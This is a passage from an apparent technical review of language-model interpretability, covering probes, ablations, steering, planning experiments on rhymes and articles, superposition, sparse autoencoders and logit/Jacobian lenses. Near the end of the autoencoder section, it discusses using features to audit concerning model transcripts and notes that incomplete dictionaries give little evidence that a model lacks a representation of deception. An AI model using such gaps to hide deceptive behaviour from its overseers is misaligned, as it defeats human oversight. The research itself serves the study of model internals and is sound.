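| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
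| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. BERT's last step therefore depends on parts of speech, or on something closely correlated with them. Probes could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing information about the boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end.

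The results for phrase boundaries changed a little when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Removing the directions for phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing those for phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with less than half a point for random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret in either setting. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

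Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a model does not necessarily use a property at the point where a probe can read it accurately.

### Changing a property without a probe

Ablating the subject's number leaves an activation that is neither singular nor plural, which a normal sentence would rarely produce. An alternative is to change the value from singular to plural. Earlier methods pushed the activation across the boundary of a trained probe, but that boundary may not match the distinction the model makes. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the model's own output instead. Their method, called HDMI, moves the activation in small steps that raise the logit $z$ of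 one verb relative to the other:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\nabla_h\,(z_{\text{are}}-z_{\text{is}})$$

At the final layer, this gradient is the unembedding vector of "are" minus that of "is".

Separately trained probes scored the edits. Completeness measures how fully the reading for the subject's grammatical number changes to the new value. Selectivity measures how little the reading for an unrelated property changes, such as the number of another noun nearby. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, and a perfect score on each measure is 1. On Wikipedia sentences in an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81, for a reliability of 0.87. The best probe-based method had a reliability of 0.77. In a small Pythia model, the two reliabilities were 0.89 and 0.61. On one type of sentence in the LLaMA model, however, HDMI's reliability was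 0.63, while a probe-based method's was 0.96.

These scores are evidence that HDMI can edit a property fairly cleanly, but they don't show whether the model uses that property. Khorasani and colleagues made the edits at the final layer, where moving along the difference between two unembedding vectors must raise the odds of "are", whatever the activation represents. The scores also come from probes rather than the model's output. A stronger test would be to edit an earlier layer and check behaviour that the edit did not directly target.

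### Reading later tokens from one activation

Claims about planning concern tokens that the model has yet to write. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single activation reveals about these tokens, using GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They took the activation at the end of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and put it into an unrelated prompt, to see whether the model would still continue with "New York City". The most successful prompt consisted of ten trained vectors instead of words. With it, the model reproduced its original prediction for the token after next more than 48% of the time. A baseline, which guessed each token from the previous one, was right 20.1% of the time.

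Pal and colleagues used only texts where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York". Accuracy was 95% when GPT-J's confidence in the next token was close to 100%, and 26% when its confidence was low, which suggests that much of the success came from predictable phrases.

The information may also be there only because it helps predict the next token. This is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the alternative to pre-caching. For example, a model has to represent New York to predict "New", and "York" may be readable for that reason alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, but counting requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen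 therefore reject the claim that models plan their responses, made in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). That paper trained probes to predict properties of a whole response from the model's activations on the prompt. The probes worked better on larger models within the same family, but this shows only that the properties can be decoded.

### A stricter definition of planning

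Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would satisfy only the first condition, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is.

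The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of both conditions. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because "accountant" follows. Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest always chose "a", and the one with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

To see how the models chose between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that imitate a feed-forward layer with a few active features. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five helped where the models had failed, while multiplying random features did not. Neither change to the planned-word features had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models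 seem to choose by default.

Most of the effect of these interventions passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". When the researchers held all the other features fixed, so that only direct effects on the logits remained, the interventions did much less. The results therefore can't be explained mainly by the "accountant" feature resembling the unembedding vector of "an" and raising its logit directly. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where Hanna and Ameisen found similar features.

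An experimenter can also force a model to prepare for a later word. Khorasani and colleagues extended HDMI to trace the gradient back from a later token. When they asked for "were" instead of "was" in "Today, he was upset", the model changed "he" to "we". The gradient calculation determined the earlier word, not the model, so the example shows that the method can control the text but isn't evidence that the model plans.

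### Choosing a rhyme

The best-known evidence for planning more than one word ahead comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, its activations already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". As Hanna and Ameisen describe the experiment, changing these representations changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, which satisfies both of their conditions.

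Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool turns an activation into a written description and turns a description back into an activation. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and converted both versions into activations. The difference between these, $\Delta$, served as the steering vector, which they added at the line break only:

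$$h'=h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One such line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive the conversion to text and back.

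"Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the edit was strong enough to override the rhyme set by the first line. The result is weaker evidence of backward planning because the opening "His hunger was like a" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit, so the model hardly had to prepare for the new ending.

### Rhymes in other models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models from three families, using probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activation at the line break. In the largest models of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes for the eighth token ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the result does not reflect a general ability to predict that far ahead.

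They then patched activations between pairs of first lines, such as a line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". If the model gets its rhyme from the patched position, a patch from the "fear" line should make it rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often this happened when they patched every layer at one position, over five pairs of lines with 20 completions each.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
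|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Patching the first line's last word worked in early layers and stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. The best single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that draw on the first line's last word. Changing only what these heads carried from that word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while doing the same with random sets of heads never did.

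In the other models, the rhyme could be decoded at the line break, but changing it only there had almost no effect. Those models may still use the activation at the line break in combination with the last word, because patching the last word also changes whatever the model later computes from it, including that activation.

Gemma-3-27B's result is also compatible with a limited kind of planning, in which the model carries only a sound past the line break and chooses a word at the end of the next line. Ma and Rui measured whether the final word rhymed, but not whether the earlier words led up to it.

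Hanna and Ameisen checked the words before the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its usual success rate of about 60%, so it met the forward condition. To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then steered the model to finish each one. The new rhyme was equally likely in both cases, so the words written under steering had not made it more likely.

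The features active during rhyming suggest why. Near the end of the second line, features that indicate the line is about to end lead the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also had an active feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". The model may therefore plan a few words ahead, but not a whole line.

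These studies concern different models, so they do not contradict the findings on Claude. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training gives a model little incentive to plan, since the training text supplies "an" even when the model has not planned for "accountant". Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs might give it more incentive, because it then has to continue from its own mistakes. No experiment has tested this explanation.

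### Events in stories

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied prediction further ahead by measuring distance in events instead of tokens. Four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories. Another language model marked 23,355 important events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. Probes then predicted the labels of coming events from the activation at the end of the current one.

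In every model, the probes predicted at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each label was. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on numerical summaries of the story so far, made by a separate text-embedding model. The probes clearly beat these predictors only for the next event. A quarrel early in a story makes a later reconciliation more likely, so a reader could guess the reconciliation from the text alone. The probes' success several events ahead is therefore weak evidence that the model contains any plan for the plot.

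Steering gave mixed results. Jung and colleagues added the probe's direction for changes between characters to the activations throughout a story, or subtracted it from them. In OLMo-3.1-32B, at the second-highest strength, adding it raised the average share of such events by 17 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, which had the highest probe scores of the four models, adding and subtracting it both reduced the share at high strengths, and the text often broke down. Even in OLMo, steering also altered the other kinds of event. The experiment shows some control over what a story contains, but because the steering acted on every token, it cannot show whether the activation at the end of one event normally determines the next event.

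### Activations outside their normal range

Large edits may produce activations that the model would never compute on its own. In the example with "key" and "keys", steering with $\alpha=1.5$ gave (2, 2), although normal readings were −1 and 1. In a real network, later layers might respond to such a vector in ways unrelated to normal processing.

Patching reduces the problem because the substitute comes from a real input, but the combination can still be unnatural. A line break that indicates a rhyme with "fear" does not normally follow a line that ends in "fright". Ma and Rui ask whether Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break in a normal run, or only after a patch. Removing that information from an otherwise normal run and checking whether the rhyme fails would help answer this.

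Controls can rule out the simplest version of the objection, that an intervention works only through general disruption. When Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the models almost never produced the new rhyme, so general disruption does not explain the successful patches at that position. Jung and colleagues compared their probe's direction with a random one of the same length. At high strengths, the random direction lowered the share of events between characters, so without the comparison they could have mistaken some general damage for an effect of the probe's direction. Experimenters can also vary the strength of an intervention and look for a gradual change in the intended property before the text deteriorates.

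### Dormant pathways

Patching along a single direction can mislead even when the edit is small, a problem Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second would change the verb if it were positive, but it is zero for every normal input. The model therefore doesn't use this activation to choose the verb.

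Now patch from the plural activation (1, 0) into the singular one (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$(-1,0)+\big((2,0)\cdot u\big)\,u=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the verb changes. The patch has turned a difference that the model does not use into a signal on a normally dormant pathway, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model stores the subject's number along the diagonal.

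Patching the entire activation exposes the error in this example, because it gives (1, 0) and the verb stays the same. This check is imperfect because, as Ma and Rui point out, a full patch can bring in other information that conflicts with the new context, so a genuine direction may sometimes have a larger effect than the whole activation. Experimenters can also split a direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then check that the part they use varies with the property in normal inputs.

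A direction can have a part that the model doesn't use without being an illusion. The steering vector (2, 2) in the first example had a component for each number, although the model used only the first. Any direction estimated from averages will include both used and unused information if both vary with the property.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

Some experiments test whether a model carries out a whole hypothesised algorithm. They need an alignment map, a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter and colleagues objected in 2025 that such tests can succeed trivially if the map can be any function.

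Suppose a lookup table pairs every activation with the sentence that produced it. The experimenter can then tell whether the subject is plural even if the model doesn't represent this. To "set" the subject to plural, the experimenter uses the table to replace the current activation with one from a sentence that the model continues with "are". The model then writes "are", as the hypothesis predicts. The same method would confirm many different algorithms that give the right answers, so the result isn't evidence for any one of them.

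The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, and to test them on inputs not used to fit them. Another check is to run the same procedure on an untrained model, where any success must come from the map. But a linear map, like a linear probe, can miss variables that a model stores nonlinearly.

A version of this objection applies to the "mouse" edit. The change to the activation was a single vector, but two large language models helped produce it, and together they form a very flexible map. The vector might make "mouse" more likely in any text instead of replacing a plan for "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 models that often did this, producing a particular word even in the middle of a children's story. Adding the "mouse" vector to ordinary prose would help distinguish between these explanations.

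## Decomposition without labels: superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and interventions can test only for properties that a researcher has thought of, such as whether a subject is plural or which rhyme is coming. A model may represent many others. To find them, researchers try to split activations into features without labels.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A natural way to start decomposing a model is to look at individual neurons in its feed-forward layers. In image models, some neurons respond to one clear thing, such as a curve, but in language models this seems to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

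*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose each feature has its own direction, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. If features outnumber neurons, they can't each have their own neuron, so a typical neuron contributes to many features. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

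Superposition is not the only possible cause of neurons that respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. One of four equally likely features is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features.

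### Three features in two dimensions

The toy model in Elhage and colleagues' work squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter activation $h$ and then tries to recover them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same model, writes it as

$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In a small example, an activation of two numbers represents three features, $b$ is zero, and the directions are 120 degrees apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An active feature has the value 1.

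| Active features | Activation | Dot products with the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the output is exactly right. When two are active, the output gives each at half its true value. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as when none are.

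This arrangement works well when the features are rarely active. Suppose each is active independently with probability $p$. A model without superposition could store two features perfectly and drop the third, giving an average squared error of $p$. With all three in superposition, the error is 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, which averages $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$. If features are active half the time, superposition is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.50. If they are active 1% of the time, superposition has an error of 0.00015, against 0.01 without it.

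Elhage and colleagues found that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a network with five features of different importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

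### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is the sum of a few feature directions, it should be possible to work backwards to the features. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this with a learned dictionary of directions $d_i$, usually many times more than the activation has numbers. In Bricken and colleagues' version, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

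$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat x$ is its reconstruction, $W_e$ is a learned matrix, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any token. Without this second term, a large dictionary could reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways. The newer TopK design drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features.

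The sparsity term can also favour merging two features into one. In the table above, the activation (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of the first two directions, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with an extra entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could reconstruct it equally well for a penalty of $\lambda$. If the two features often occur together, training may therefore learn the combination as a single feature. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction cannot reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

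Training a sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of features without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual way to label them. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't, and proposes what the first group has in common. A language model then marks which texts contain the proposed concept, and researchers score the label by checking whether the feature is active on the same texts.

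### From one layer to large models

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron that matched the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

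Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder learned only from activations, with no information about their effect on predictions, so this is good evidence that the model uses the feature. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a feature whose activity correlated with that of the original at 0.91. But Bricken and colleagues picked features that were easy to check, and even this one missed some Arabic text, including the common prefix "al-", where another feature was active.

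*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model keep mentioning the bridge in its answers. Other researchers scaled the method to GPT-4.

Because the method doesn't need labels, it also works on sequences that people can't read. Simon and Zou trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins, and found features that match known binding sites and structural motifs. Brixi and colleagues found features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, that mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene's transcript that a cell keeps, and introns, the parts it cuts out. Researchers can compare these features with existing annotations of proteins and genomes, which is a firmer test than a label from a language model.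 A feature that matches no annotation could be a discovery or an artefact, and researchers need further experiments to find out which.

### Different runs find different features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, which they should not do if the model has one true set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. For Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 32,000. For Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared in a dictionary of 131,000.

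Some features without a counterpart were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1. The overlap between runs rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty than for TopK ones.

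Later work suggests the differences matter less than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the later study used a different model and dictionary and required only the decoder vectors to match.

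Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words and punctuation. To compare the two groups' importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from each group, taking four times as many unstable ones because these were active less often. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

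The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but different runs divided that region differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, because dictionaries that disagree cannot all have recovered the true features. Agreement on a region is a weaker result, but it may be the most one can expect if the model does not represent everything as separate directions.

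### Circles and curves

Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent weekdays and months as points on circles. They discovered some of these circles by grouping autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. They intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

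A circle takes two dimensions, and no pair of directions in it is special. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees. With dictionary entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, Tuesday is 1.07 times the first entry plus 0.90 times the second. If we rotate the entries by 30 degrees, the weights become 1.14 and 0.42. Both reconstructions are exact, and the sparsity penalty over a whole week is almost the same. Two training runs could therefore learn different entries for the same circle, none of which stands for a day.

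A larger dictionary could have one entry for each day of the week, which would be easier to label. But the order of the days would then be visible only in the angles between the entries.

Gurnee and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line along a curve that winds through several dimensions of its activation space. The model uses this count when it writes text with a fixed line width and has to determine whether the next word fits. Attention heads rotate the curve, which lets the model compare the count with the line width and detect that the end of the line is near.

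The autoencoder split the curve into overlapping stretches, with each feature active over a range of counts. From the labels alone, the features would look like separate detectors for short, medium and long lines. The researchers used the features to find the right part of the activations, but they had to study the features' joint geometry to see that the model was tracking one continuous quantity.

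### Good scores without the right features

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations and how well the labels given to its features predict when those features are active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that scores well has found the right features. They built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave each of four autoencoder designs a dictionary with one entry per direction.

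When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they captured about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four captured about 71% of the variance, so a fairly good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are correct.

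They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of them at or near random values. These restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

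The restricted version that reconstructed best still had considerable room to learn, because its directions could move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start. Even so, the comparison shows that these measures barely distinguish a freely learned dictionary from a heavily constrained one.

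In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained model. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

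The features themselves were different. Those from random models mostly responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers", which made them easy to label. A random network still preserves information about which words are in its input, and most words are rare, so an autoencoder can find word features without any learned computation. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, such as words about economic development. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average label score doesn't measure what a model has learned, not that autoencoders miss it. They also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

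### Simple probes on labelled tasks

Another test is whether features help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers, and compared these probes with logistic regression and four other methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They expected features to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe built from meaningful features should need less data.

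To imitate a practitioner, they used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, then measured its accuracy on the test set. Adding feature-based probes to the available methods slightly reduced average performance under normal conditions and did not meaningfully improve it when data were scarce or unbalanced. With mislabelled data, the feature-based probes did no better than logistic regression.

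The features also transferred poorly when the test inputs changed. One feature had a 0.99 probability of ranking an English sentence that contained the phrase "living room" above one that didn't, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate the restriction to English.

Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for feature-based probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. When all probes read only the last token, the feature-based ones beat the other methods on only 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when only the feature-based probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also do so, with learned weights, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage came from comparing features with a weak alternative.

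Peng and colleagues report similar results from Wu and colleagues, who tested 500 concepts. Simple methods detected the concepts better than autoencoder features did, and prompting or fine-tuning a model worked better than strengthening a feature to make it write about a concept. After these negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

This was partly predictable, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. A probe on features is therefore at a disadvantage unless the features organise the information better. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. Their results are a good reason not to use an autoencoder to detect a known concept, but they don't show whether its features are real.

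### Finding hypotheses

Peng and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that these tests all start with a known concept. Researchers can also use an autoencoder to find concepts they didn't already have in mind, for example by listing the features that best predict which headlines people click on. Lindsey and colleagues' rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku started from features found this way.

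Unstable features are less of a problem when they are used to generate hypotheses, because separate experiments can test those hypotheses. It is still uncertain whether autoencoders do this better than simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder on the task of telling ChatGPT's text from human writing, and found a feature that responded mostly to full stops. This revealed a flaw in the data, since the machine-written texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often ended in a space. They later found the same flaw with a logistic regression probe, by checking which tokens in a large collection of text activated it most. But an ordinary probe finds one direction for a whole task, whereas an autoencoder can split the task into several patterns to check separately.

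Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe this kind of use in safety research. Researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves in a concerning way, then look for important active features and investigate them. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In a preliminary experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Anthropic researchers trained an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole conversational turn. A language model acting as judge preferred the resulting features as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. But because averaging removes specific words and phrases, the right turn could be identified among ten from these features only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

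Some researchers had hoped that a complete list of a model's features might let them verify claims such as "this model will never lie". Current dictionaries are far from complete. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data suggest that rare features are the most likely to be missing, and these could include a representation involved in rare but dangerous behaviour. So if a dictionary has no feature for deception, that is little evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

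## Reading activations as vocabulary words: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Lens methods turn a language model's earlier activations into ranked lists of words by applying the unembedding matrix, which the model itself applies only to its final activation. This matrix has one vector per token, so each vector already has a label, whereas someone has to label the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns.

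### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It treats the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before $W_U$. In the worked example of "the cat sat on the", which leaves out the rescaling, the logit lens gives "mat" a probability of 0.42 at the start, 0.71 after the attention layer and 0.72 for the final activation, (2, 1).

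In GPT-2, the top words in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the top word often settled well before the last layer. After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", the lens gave "million" in some middle layers, and the model finally predicted a comma.

The logit lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer, though they don't have to. Suppose a middle layer holds (−1, 2), which is (2, 1) rotated by a quarter turn, and later layers rotate it back. The model still predicts "mat", but the logit lens computes logits of −1 for "mat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ran", and so ranks "dog" first. This mismatch is most likely in early layers, because they are followed by the most processing.

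Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, it learns a correction, made up of a linear map and a constant, that is trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. It could learn to undo the quarter turn, but this training also rewards it for predicting the answer too soon. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" lower down or missing. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant, which is the same for every input.

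### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to read what an activation contains at its own layer, not what the model will eventually make of it. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained correction with a measurement of cause and effect:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number of the activation there would change each number of the final activation, both at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. This table of derivatives is a Jacobian matrix.
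3. Average these tables over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts, taken from text similar to the model's pretraining data. The result is one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$, then rescale it and apply the unembedding as usual.

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

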